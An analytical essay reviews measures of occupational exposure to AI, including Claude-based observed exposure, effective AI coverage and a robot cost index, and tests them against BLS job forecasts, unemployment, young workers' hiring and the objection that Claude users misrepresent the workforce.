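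The investment firm Apollo (2026) calls observed usage the most accurate basis for an exposure measure, but that depends on what the measure is meant to predict. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores only partly explain who adopts AI. Apollo reports that the scores account for about half of the variation in adoption between workers, and that personal factors account for much of the rest.

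### Weighting tasks by Claude's success rate

Effective AI coverage, which Appel and colleagues published seven weeks before observed exposure came out, also weights tasks by working time but scores each one by how often Claude succeeds at it:

*effective AI coverage = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × success rate)*

The success rate comes from Claude's own judgement of whether it completed what the user asked. It replaces the extra weight that observed exposure gives to automated use. The calculation also has no test of theoretical capability, uses only conversations from the Claude app, and includes any task with at least 15 conversations.

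These differences can change a score considerably. The invented occupation, whose four tasks fill 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the day, has an observed exposure of 0.47. If all four tasks have at least 15 conversations and Claude succeeds at them 70%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, effective AI coverage is 0.28 + 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.63. Effective AI coverage is higher because it includes a task that people rarely bring to Claude and another that the 2023 raters considered infeasible.

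The two measures also differ in how they count failure. If people hand a task over completely and Claude gets it wrong half the time, the task scores 1 in observed exposure but 0.5 in effective AI coverage. Leaving out failure rates weakens observed exposure as a measure of displacement risk, because they matter to an employer deciding whether to replace a worker. But effective AI coverage scores a task the same whether Claude does it unaided or a person guides it throughout.

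Appel and colleagues found that effective coverage is generally lower than the share of tasks that appear in Claude's traffic for occupations where that share is close to 100%, because Claude fails at some of the tasks or misses those that take the most time. For radiologists and medical transcriptionists, effective coverage is higher than the share of tasks. Claude covers few of a radiologist's tasks, but it has high success rates on the two most important, interpreting images and writing reports.

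The radiology result needs some caution because a conversation about a scan may come from a patient or a student, and Claude's own assessment that it answered well is not a medical check. Users also choose what to bring to Claude, and if they avoid requests they expect to fail, the observed success rate will be higher than the rate for all the work in an occupation.

Success rates probably change the ranking less than the time weights do. In the Claude app, tasks that require less than a high-school education succeed about 70% of the time, and college-level tasks 66%. If rates differ this little between occupations, including them lowers most scores by about a third without changing their order much. The lower level can still matter. When Appel and colleagues allowed for failures, their estimate of how much AI could add to annual growth in US labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points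 to 1.2 using app data, and to 1.0 using API data.

Appel and colleagues also examined how skilled the remaining work would be, which neither coverage score shows. They estimated the education needed for each task and removed the tasks for which people use Claude. Travel agents would lose trip planning and keep simpler work such as collecting payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. If education is a good guide to expertise, Autor and Thompson's theory implies lower wages but more jobs for travel agents, and the reverse for property managers. Education is an imperfect guide, since wiring a circuit breaker takes expertise that electricians don't get from years of schooling.

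### Adding robots and their cost

Anthropic's robot index, published in September 2026, covers the physical work that observed exposure leaves out. Anthropic defined robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, rated what current ones can do, and then compared their cost with that of human labour.

Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time, and robots can do 74% of that, or about 34% of the total, but mostly in limited settings. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the index, explains that the researchers distinguished three kinds of setting. Some robots work only in places designed for them, such as assembly lines. Others can work in fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and a few can handle unpredictable surroundings, such as public roads.

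Taking cost into account reduces the figure from 34% to 0.3%. Packing is one of the few jobs in which robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks. Robots can also weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, including moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the work, would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Even if robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only 0.8% of working time. Anthropic estimates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year. By then, a robot would cost about 70% less than today. A faster fall in prices would shorten the 40 years considerably.

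Observed exposure doesn't include cost directly, but the usage data partly reflect it, since a business is unlikely to keep paying for API requests that cost more than they save. The robot index estimates cost instead of observing which jobs employers have given to robots. In that respect it is closer to the theoretical ratings by Eloundou and colleagues than to observed exposure, though unlike those ratings, it also estimates whether the technology would be worth buying.

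### Whether earlier indices overpredicted automation

Massenkoff and McCrory call the poor record of past forecasts a "reason for humility". Their main example is the offshoring study, and they don't name any earlier AI index that predicted too much automation.

In that 2009 study, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He said he was not estimating how many would actually move. The evidence that most of these jobs kept growing appears to come from Adam Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019), which Massenkoff and McCrory list among their references.

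That growth is a strong reason not to read Blinder's figure as a forecast of job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he rated the jobs correctly. An employer may keep work in the United States even though someone abroad could do it, and an occupation can grow while losing some jobs to other countries. Offshoring is also an imperfect comparison for AI, because it usually moves a job or a group of tasks to another person, whereas software may automate one task and leave the rest with the same worker.

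Frey and Osborne's best-known figure has had a similar history. They estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 0.7, perhaps within a decade or two. They too did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate. Since 2013, American employers have added more than 20 million jobs, and Massenkoff and McCrory put unemployment at about 4%. Frey and Osborne's claim was about what machines would be able to do, and their second decade runs until 2033, but the 47% would look badly wrong if it had been a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

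Employment can grow even in an occupation with high technical potential for automation. Frey and Osborne gave restaurant cooks a 0.96 probability of computerization, but Nordqvist reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 12.1% between 2025 and 2035. That projection doesn't show that machines can't cook, because expected demand for cooks also depends on how often people eat out and what a kitchen robot costs.

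A better objection to the 47% is that it counts whole occupations. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on the tasks individual workers do, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations also do work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face. Like the 47%, the 9% is an estimate of what could be automated, so it supports the view that Frey and Osborne overstated what machines could do, which employment figures alone can't establish.

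It can also take decades to find out whether a job was vulnerable. Steele and Cruz describe how the number of American bank tellers grew between 1975 and 2010 despite the spread of cash machines. The machines led to more branches, which hired tellers to sell other products. In 2010, a prediction that computers would reduce the number of tellers would have looked clearly wrong. Teller jobs then fell by two thirds as customers moved to mobile banking, a different technology from the one people had worried about.

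Rankings are easier to test than percentages, because a ranking can be useful even if the changes come later than expected. Tests of these rankings have had mixed results. Steele and Cruz cite a study of American job postings from 2010 to 2018 in which Felten and colleagues' scores predicted growth in AI-related vacancies somewhat better than those of Webb or Brynjolfsson and colleagues. This suggests their index identified where employers would adopt AI, at least before ChatGPT.

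The ranking was a worse guide to job losses. Levanon compared the scores of Felten and colleagues and of Eloundou and colleagues with official employment data up to 2025. Both indices rate much professional work at least as exposed as clerical work, but clerical and sales employment fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew faster. In one index, more exposed occupations tended to grow slightly more (a correlation of 0.28). This counts against using the scores to predict who will lose work first, but it doesn't contradict their definition of exposure, which includes AI that makes workers more productive.

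Other evidence does link exposure to later declines in employment and wages. Appel and colleagues cite Webb's finding that both fell in exposed occupations after patents appeared for technologies that could automate their tasks. Anthropic likewise found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs with greater exposure to robots than in other jobs. Import competition may explain part of that pattern, since many factory jobs that robots can do were also exposed to foreign trade.

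## Testing the scores against job forecasts, unemployment and hiring

If observed exposure identifies the jobs that AI is likely to displace, high-scoring occupations should eventually do worse than others. Massenkoff and McCrory looked for signs of this in official job forecasts, unemployment rates and how often young people start new jobs.

### Official job forecasts

Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects each occupation's employment ten years ahead. Massenkoff and McCrory fitted a straight line relating observed exposure to projected growth from 2024 to 2034, giving larger occupations more weight. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure.

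On that line, employment of computer programmers would grow about 4.5 percentage points less over ten years than employment in an occupation with zero exposure. That gap is larger than the 3.1% growth BLS expects in total employment. But the average occupation has an observed exposure of 7.7%, which corresponds to a gap of less than half a point.

The line also predicts growth in individual occupations poorly, as five of the ten most exposed occupations show. The projections for programmers and support specialists come from TechInformed, and the others from BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) and related tables.

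| Occupation | Observed exposure | Projected change in jobs, 2024–34 | Main reason BLS gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% | −6% | Automation, and other computer occupations taking over the work |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% | −5.5% | Chatbots let fewer staff help more customers |
| Medical records specialists | 66.7% | +7.1% | Demand for healthcare outweighs gains in efficiency |
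| Information security analysts | 40–57% | +28.5% | More cyberattacks |
| Computer user support specialists | 40–57% | −4% | Chatbots solve most users' problems |

If exposure alone determined job growth, employment of information security analysts would grow one or two percentage points faster than employment of programmers. BLS projects a gap of more than 34 points. Medical records specialists have nearly the same exposure as customer service representatives, but BLS expects an ageing population's healthcare needs to create more medical records work than AI saves.

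Massenkoff and McCrory say the result offers "some validation" but call the relationship slight. They found no relationship between projected growth and β alone. A likely reason is that the two categories with the highest theoretical capability have opposite forecasts. According to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), BLS expects office and administrative jobs to shrink by 3.9%, the worst outlook of its 22 groups, while computer and mathematical jobs are among the fastest growing. Usage data help distinguish between some highly rated jobs. For example, architecture and engineering jobs have a theoretical capability of 85% but very little observed exposure, and BLS expects them to grow faster than average.

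### How independent the forecasts are

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the projections as independently derived. The BLS published them in 2025, before the observed exposure scores existed, so its analysts could not have used the scores. But the analysts did account for AI in the projections, and they drew on one of the sources used to build the scores.

BLS staff used exposure scores to decide which occupations to research, according to the agency's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They started with the scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans and later updated them with those by Eloundou and colleagues. After the research, they adjusted some of the projections. The practice predates the 2024–34 projections. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, presented case studies based on what the agency knew in June 2024. BLS mentions AI in its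 outlook for at least five of the ten occupations with the highest observed exposure: programmers, customer service representatives, medical records specialists, sales representatives and information security analysts.

The scores and the BLS forecasts therefore agree partly because both reflect the same developments. When companies use chatbots to answer customers, a BLS analyst may lower the forecast for customer service representatives. If some of those chatbots run on Claude, their use also raises the occupation's observed exposure. Both changes are reasonable, but neither shows that the jobs will disappear.

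BLS analysts used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to choose occupations, then judged each one separately. β does not track the resulting projections, as it would if BLS had simply turned the ratings into growth rates. For example, the analysts expect AI to increase demand for software developers and project 15.8% growth.

Trends older than language models may also explain part of the relationship. BLS notes that automation has long limited office employment. It also projects 12.4% growth in healthcare support, which includes home health and personal care aides, the largest occupation in the economy. These aides do mostly hands-on work and probably have little observed exposure, so their growth would tilt the regression line downwards even if no analyst had considered AI. Running the same regression on projections from before ChatGPT would help test this explanation, because a similar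 slope could not reflect analysts' views on generative AI.

Even a fully independent forecast is only as good a test as its accuracy allows. The finding that government projections add little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends comes from a working paper that Massenkoff himself wrote in 2025, *How predictable is job destruction?*

BLS's own review, *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, is slightly more favourable. It compares the agency's projections for 2014 to 2024 with a simple model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. BLS correctly predicted whether a broad group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. For detailed occupations, its total error was 7% smaller than the simple model's, and its projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations. Its errors were about 30% smaller for office and administrative work and 27% smaller for computer and mathematical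 work, two groups that matter here. Still, a model that assumes no change in shares is probably easier to beat than one that continues past trends.

The projections would be least useful if AI changed the labour market quickly. BLS assumes that technology will affect jobs at its historical pace, and it says its methods are not designed for rapid change. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, updated in August 2026, BLS acknowledges that AI could speed up technological progress, but says it adjusts its projections conservatively, where the evidence is convincing. If AI displaced workers within a few years, good exposure scores might differ from these projections and still be right.

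Later BLS projections may also be less independent of the exposure measure. BLS has since sorted occupations into AI exposure categories based partly on Claude usage. If its analysts use those categories in their forecasts, repeating the regression would partly compare Claude data with itself.

### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Unemployment rates measure what has happened to workers, so they test the scores more directly than forecasts do. Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. A fall in job advertisements is harder to interpret, since employers may be advertising more jobs in a related occupation.

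Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, which records unemployed people's previous jobs, so a programmer who loses their job still counts as a programmer. They gave each respondent the score of their current or previous occupation, using a conversion table from the Economic Innovation Group to match O\*NET's occupation codes to the survey's. They then compared workers in the top quarter of observed exposure with the 30% of workers who have none, using data from 2016 onwards.

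They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's unemployment changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

*estimated effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the zero-exposure group)*

Suppose unemployment rose from 2.6% to 3.1% in the exposed group and from 5.2% to 5.5% in the other. The increases would be 0.5 and 0.3 percentage points, so the estimated effect would be 0.2 points. The method allows one group to have higher unemployment all along.

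Massenkoff and McCrory found a small average increase in unemployment in the exposed group relative to the other, but it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also raised the cutoff for high exposure from the median to the 95th percentile, looked separately at workers aged 22 to 25, and replaced the survey responses with unemployment insurance claims. None of these checks showed a clear effect.

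### What the comparison could detect

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could have detected a relative increase of about 1 percentage point. With unemployment at about 3% in the exposed group, that would mean a rise of a third. They give two examples of larger shocks:

- If employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, unemployment in the top quarter would rise from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%.
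- If white-collar workers had their own version of the Great Recession, in which national unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%, the rate in the top quarter would rise from 3% to 6%.

Neither has happened, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. BLS counts about 170 million US jobs, so the top quarter by exposure contains roughly 42 million workers. One percentage point of unemployment among them is more than 400,000 people. AI could have put 200,000 or 300,000 of them out of work without a clear change showing up in the results.

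The comparison also assumes that, without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That was not true during the pandemic, when unemployment rose much more among workers with no exposure, who are more likely to work in person. After 2022, a downturn in restaurants could have raised unemployment in the zero-exposure group and hidden an effect of AI, while a downturn in the technology industry could have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

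These figures leave out some people who lose work or can't find it. A customer service representative who loses that job and takes one in a warehouse counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work counts as outside the labour force. A graduate seeking a first job counts as unemployed but has no previous occupation, so the researchers can't assign a score.

The result is therefore better evidence about the labour market than about the quality of the scores. If few people have lost their jobs to AI so far, even a perfect exposure measure would show no effect. If many have, the measure could still show no effect because the scores put too many workers in the wrong group. The O-ring argument also gives a reason to expect no effect yet, because it implies that jobs may be safe until AI covers all their tasks.

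The timing also makes this a weak test of whether the scores can predict anything. Massenkoff and McCrory sorted workers by how people used Claude in August and November 2025, but most of the unemployment data come from before then. A real test of prediction would need data from later months.

### McCrory's update in July 2026

McCrory posted a long essay on X in July 2026 that covered some of those later months. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory used newer BLS data and again found that workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not become worse off relative to other workers. Anthropic does not appear to have recalculated the scores, so the update probably tests the original ones.

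The wider labour market was also healthy, according to 新智元. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and new claims for unemployment benefits had been low for four years. Job advertisements for software engineers had been recovering since May 2025, faster than those for other jobs. That recovery makes it harder to read observed exposure simply as a forecast of job losses, although software engineers are a broader group than the programmers at the top of the exposure list.

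According to Lichtenberg, McCrory does not expect AI to have raised unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027. He bases this on how people work with the models. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes passages in which he writes that the abilities of AI models are improving fast but "remain stubbornly jagged", and that people with more expertise complete their tasks more often and recover better from Claude's mistakes. If Claude could do the work alone, the user's expertise should matter less.

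This explanation fits the unemployment data, but it also suggests that a high exposure score may not mean a high risk of displacement. An occupation can score highly because people hand many of its tasks to Claude, even if employers still need someone to choose the tasks and check the results.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, supports the finding on employment. Edlich and Slok used Claude usage data from the Anthropic Economic Index to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly in occupations where people used AI more. Their study tests the usage data behind observed exposure rather than the score itself. If the wage result holds up, AI's first effects may appear in wages rather than unemployment.

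### Hiring of young workers

Employers who need fewer people can stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and this affects young people first. Massenkoff and McCrory found flat unemployment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, but many in this group are looking for their first job or have left the labour force, so the researchers looked at hiring directly.

The Current Population Survey interviews the same people in successive months, so researchers can see when someone reports a job they did not have a month earlier. For each month, Massenkoff and McCrory calculated the percentage of people aged 22 to 25 who started a job in a highly exposed occupation and the percentage who started one in an occupation with zero exposure.

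The two rates began to diverge in 2024. Each month, about 2% of young people still started jobs in zero-exposure occupations, while the rate for highly exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate for exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. Because that average includes 2023, before the rates diverged, the decline since 2024 is probably larger. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

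The 14% drop is in the rate at which young people start exposed jobs, not in the number of young people with jobs. If 20 in every 1,000 young people had been starting an exposed job each month, a 14% drop would leave about 17. Few survey respondents start such a job in any one month, which helps explain why the result is only just statistically significant.

It was also one of several results Massenkoff and McCrory examined, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. But they did not pick this age group after searching through many, and an earlier study of payroll records had already reported a decline at exactly these ages.

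Even if the drop is real, its meaning is uncertain, because the young people may have stayed in their jobs, found work in another occupation or gone back to school. Surveys also tend to measure job changes less reliably than employment, because one wrong answer about last month's job can create a false job change or hide a real one.

TechInformed reports that Figure 7, which charts this result, had the labels of its two groups swapped when the paper came out on 5 March, and that Anthropic corrected it on 8 March. The original chart therefore appeared to show that hiring had slowed in the jobs with no exposure, the opposite of the finding. Copies and screenshots from the first three days may still have the wrong labels.

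In his July essay, McCrory accepted that young people were finding it harder to get jobs in highly exposed occupations, but he did not attribute all of this to AI. 新智元 reports that he pointed out that the American labour market had cooled more since 2022 than in any previous period without a recession. Employers were laying off few people but also hiring few, which is hardest on those starting a career. He also said that the effects of tighter monetary policy and remote work are difficult to separate from those of AI.

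A general hiring slowdown would not by itself explain why the decline appears in exposed occupations but not in those with zero exposure. A slowdown that was worse in office work for other reasons, such as companies hiring too many people during the pandemic, could explain it.

### Payroll records and the weight of automation

The payroll study is more precise because it covers far more people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms up to September 2025. In the most exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers had risen by 6% to 9%.

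Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, in case young workers in exposed jobs were concentrated in struggling firms. They found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed. The decline remained when they excluded technology firms or jobs that people can do remotely.

These headline results do not test observed exposure because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of theoretical capability. The results show that fewer young people have been working in some occupations that a language model could affect, but not whether adding Claude usage to the ratings would identify those occupations any better.

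Another part of the study is more relevant because it uses Claude data to separate occupations where AI mostly automates work from those where it mostly augments it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew in occupations where AI use was most augmentative.

This supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automated use more weight, and it is the best labour-market evidence for that choice. It also raises doubts about the half weight for augmentative use. Observed exposure would be 1 for a job in which people hand every task to Claude, 0.5 for one in which they do every task together with Claude, and 0 for one in which they never use it. If augmentative use goes with growing employment, 0.5 is too high a score for the second job's displacement risk, which might be the same as the third job's or even lower.

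This evidence alone does not yet justify changing the weight. The pattern concerns only young workers, and occupations with a lot of augmentative use may have grown for unrelated reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that factors other than AI may have contributed to their results.

The timing is also disputed. The declines in the payroll data are clearest from late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, but Massenkoff and McCrory's hiring rates do not diverge until 2024. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, as its title indicates, puts the start of the deterioration earlier still. In reply to this kind of objection, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment before language models came into wide use, even when unemployment jumped during the pandemic.

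Another limitation of observed exposure is that it doesn't account for age. A programmer aged 23 and one aged 45 get the same score, but their prospects seem to have diverged. An unemployment comparison that combines all ages could miss a real effect on younger programmers.

The wage results are less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in salary trends between more and less exposed occupations, but Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth where people used AI more. The two studies measured exposure differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

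### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Massenkoff and McCrory suggested studying recent graduates with qualifications for exposed jobs next. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates in general, using the Current Population Survey up to August 2026. Their sample was people aged 22 to 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and who were no longer studying.

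Unemployment among recent college graduates is almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because many people finish college at the same time. Comparing summer with spring would therefore show a jump every year. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers and found no spike. They also found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

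The official unemployment rate generally leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate for recent graduates, but even this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026.

This main comparison sorts people by age and education and uses no exposure scores, so it can't show whether observed exposure picks out the right occupations. Its result is also compatible with the drop in hiring that Massenkoff and McCrory found. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but not as a new hire in an exposed occupation.

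Fairlie and Wu then tested whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's AI exposure or to how easily people can do the job from home. They report some evidence that unemployment was higher in jobs that are easier to do from home. This matters for observed exposure because many of the highest-scoring jobs, including programming and data entry, can be done from home. If employers have become less willing to train beginners remotely, for example, hiring into these jobs would fall even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a decline in jobs that people have to do on site. Massenkoff and McCrory describe no similar check for their 14% drop, so it is harder to tell how much of it comes from AI.

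## Whether Claude conversations represent the workforce

Massenkoff and McCrory apply their scores to workers across the United States, but their usage data come only from people and companies that chose Claude. In May 2026, Yin and Ogut objected that Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce, so the data overstate some occupations and understate others. In April, Bick and colleagues had objected that the programs that sort chats into tasks often choose the wrong ones, and they updated their figures in August. This is a separate problem, because it would remain even if Claude's users were representative.

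### Platform selection

The table compares each group's share of US jobs with its share of Claude conversations in February 2026. The last column shows how many workers said in a 2024 national survey that they had used generative AI at work. All figures come from Yin and Ogut.

| Occupational group | Share of US jobs | Share of Claude app conversations | Share of API traffic | Workers who had used AI at work |
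|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% | 55% |
| Office and administrative | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% | 23% |
| Education | 5.8% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 40% |
| Management | 7.1% | 4.3% | 3.4% | 52% |
| Food preparation | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 17% |

Computing has more than 100 times as many app conversations per job as food preparation. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in AI use, since computing workers were almost six times as likely to say they had used AI at work. The rest could arise because computing workers have more conversations each or prefer Claude to other products, or because people in other jobs also ask for help with code.

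Anthropic doesn't know its users' occupations, so the 32% is the share of conversations that resemble a computing task, not the share that computing workers had. If a biologist asks Claude to fix a script, that conversation counts as computing. Yin and Ogut treat these shares as the occupational make-up of Claude's users, which probably exaggerates how many are programmers.

### How the reweighting works

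Yin and Ogut assume that a score built from Claude data equals an occupation's true exposure multiplied by how overrepresented the occupation is, plus some error. To remove the overrepresentation, they make two calculations:

*representation ratio = share of Claude conversations ÷ share of US jobs*

*reweighted score = original score ÷ representation ratio*

Suppose one occupation accounts for 4% of conversations and 1% of jobs, and has a score of 0.6. Its representation ratio is 4, so its reweighted score is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. A second occupation accounts for 1% of conversations and 2% of jobs, and has a score of 0.3. Its ratio is 0.5, so its score doubles to 0.6 and it now ranks above the first.

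Yin and Ogut then repeated the comparison with official job forecasts. With the original scores, projected ten-year job growth was 0.70 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure (about 13 points on the 0-to-100 scale). With the reweighted scores, it was 0.38 points lower. They conclude that 45% of the published relationship comes from the mix of occupations on Claude, and that the true figure lies between 0.38 and 0.70.

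That range depends on the assumption, which they cannot check, that any bias in the tasks people bring to Claude within an occupation runs in the same direction as the bias between occupations. Both estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.18. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from roughly 0.35 to 1.05 for the first and from 0.04 to 0.72 for the second.

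The two teams also aim to measure different things. Yin and Ogut define true exposure as the share of an occupation's work that AI could take over or assist, whether or not anyone uses it, while Massenkoff and McCrory want to know where people do use it. If programmers have more conversations with Claude because they use AI more, dividing by the representation ratio removes part of what observed exposure is meant to capture.

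### Whether this applies to the published scores

Yin and Ogut's correction assumes that observed exposure is β weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, so dividing by the representation ratio undoes the weighting. But in Anthropic's measure, a feasible task only has to pass the usage threshold to count, and further conversations don't affect the measure unless they change the mix of automated and augmentative use.

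The scores that Yin and Ogut reweighted nevertheless appear to be the published ones. They cover 756 occupations, with an average of 0.076 and a maximum of 0.745, matching the figures Anthropic released. Yin and Ogut therefore seem to have divided the scores by a ratio that was never a factor in them.

In the example above, suppose people in the first occupation start having twice as many conversations of the same kind. The occupation's observed exposure stays at 0.6, but its representation ratio rises from 4 to almost 8, and its reweighted score falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. Reweighting therefore makes the score depend on the number of conversations, even though the original score did not.

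The same problem appears in the rankings. Yin and Ogut report that statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed occupations before reweighting, and that customer service representatives rise 145 places after it. But customer service representatives are already second in Anthropic's published ranking. The rankings differ because, according to a note to Yin and Ogut's chart, it starts from each occupation's share of Claude app conversations in February 2026 rather than its observed exposure.

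Their appendix compares the most exposed quarter of occupations in Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment analysis with the quarter that has the highest share of app conversations. The overlap is 0.19 on a scale where 1 means the groups are identical. If the groups are the same size, they share only about a third of their occupations, so a flaw in one ranking need not affect the other.

The 0.38 figure is therefore not a reliable correction to the published result. Even if it were, the relationship would still be negative and statistically significant.

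Yin and Ogut also simulate dividing a $10 billion retraining fund by share of Claude conversations or by share of jobs. Using conversations sends $3.87 billion to well-paid, highly educated occupations that the jobs-based rule would not favour. This is a good argument against using raw conversation counts to plan retraining, but the simulation doesn't test a plan that uses observed exposure.

### Replacing the Claude data with other sources

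Yin and Ogut also ran the job-forecast comparison with other exposure data. A negative number in the table means more exposed occupations have weaker projected growth.

| Exposure data | Difference in projected growth per standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.70 |
| Claude app conversations, December 2024 | +0.43 (not significant) |
| Claude app conversations, February 2026 | −0.68 |
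| Claude API traffic, February 2026 | +0.34 (not significant) |
| Microsoft Copilot | −1.50 |
| ChatGPT | +1.74 |
| Workers' own reports of AI use | +1.67 |

The results vary widely and don't all deserve the same weight. The ChatGPT figure comes from data on just five broad groups of occupations, which Yin and Ogut spread across 1,112 detailed occupations by giving every occupation in a group the same value. The estimate is therefore much less certain than it would be with separate data for each occupation. The Claude rows use conversation shares alone, without the capability ratings or the threshold.

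The survey result is harder to dismiss. Occupations in which more workers say they use AI are projected to grow faster, the opposite of what Massenkoff and McCrory found for observed exposure. The result covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents, but it makes sense if many of these workers use AI to do more or better work. It is also a reason not to treat observed exposure as a general measure of AI adoption.

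The other test concerns actual employment. Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million American Community Survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. They repeated the estimate with ten exposure measures, keeping the rest of the method the same. With observed exposure, employment was 0.14 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Reweighting reduced the difference by 93%, to 0.01 points.

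They describe all ten employment estimates as negative, but also report that data from the Claude app and the API give opposite signs. Both statements are correct because they refer to different calculations, as the table shows.

| Claude data | Conversation share as the exposure score | Combined measure rebuilt from this data |
|---|---|---|
| App, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.087 |
| App, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.076 |
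| API, August 2025 | −0.144 | +0.015 |
| API, February 2026 | −0.152 | +0.055 |

The ten measures include the conversation shares in the middle column, where the app and API estimates have the same sign. The signs differ only when Yin and Ogut rebuild the combined measure, which includes capability ratings, from app or API traffic alone. None of the positive API estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they are not clear evidence of an opposite effect.

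Yin and Ogut attribute the difference to the users, because Anthropic runs the same models and classifier on both app and API traffic. But people also use Claude differently in the app and through the API, and a single API request may give the classifier less information than a full conversation.

The date of the usage data matters less for the combined measure than for conversation shares. Between the first and last releases, the estimate from app conversation shares nearly doubled, from −0.116 to −0.222. When Yin and Ogut rebuilt the combined measure with each release, its estimate shrank from −0.113 to −0.083, a much smaller change.

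The 93% fall is also less striking because the original estimate depends on the pandemic years. Without 2020 and 2021, the effect for observed exposure is −0.003 instead of −0.139, which leaves almost nothing for reweighting to remove. This is probably because in-person jobs, which tend to have low exposure, lost many workers in those years and then recovered. Their recovery makes exposed jobs look worse by comparison after 2022, even if AI had no effect.

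It is also unclear whether the comparison is sound, because it requires employment in more and less exposed occupations to have followed similar trends before 2023. Yin and Ogut first report that none of seven measures fails a test for similar trends, but later report that six of ten fail. These estimates are therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI, though they show that researchers can get different answers by choosing different usage data.

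### What remains of the objection

The threshold keeps an excess of programming conversations from inflating observed exposure, but it doesn't correct for a shortage of conversations about other work. Suppose two occupations each have a task that nobody else does, and their workers use Claude for it equally often. If the sample contains one record for every 200 workers, an occupation with 400,000 workers produces 2,000 records and passes the minimum of 100. An occupation with 8,000 workers produces only 40, so its task scores zero.

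The same can happen to a large occupation whose workers prefer another product. In Yin and Ogut's figures from the 2024 survey, which let people name several products, only 12% of those who used AI at work used Claude, compared with 73% for ChatGPT, 46% for Gemini and 40% for AI built into other software. These shares may have changed, but an occupation that relies on AI inside its own specialised software could still be highly exposed and score zero.

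Reweighting can't solve this problem, because more than half of the published scores are zero and dividing them by any ratio leaves them at zero, however underrepresented the occupations are. It would be better to make the correction before applying the threshold, for example by requiring a minimum number of records relative to the number of people who do the task. Small occupations would then face the same test as large ones, although their results would be less certain because they would be based on fewer conversations.

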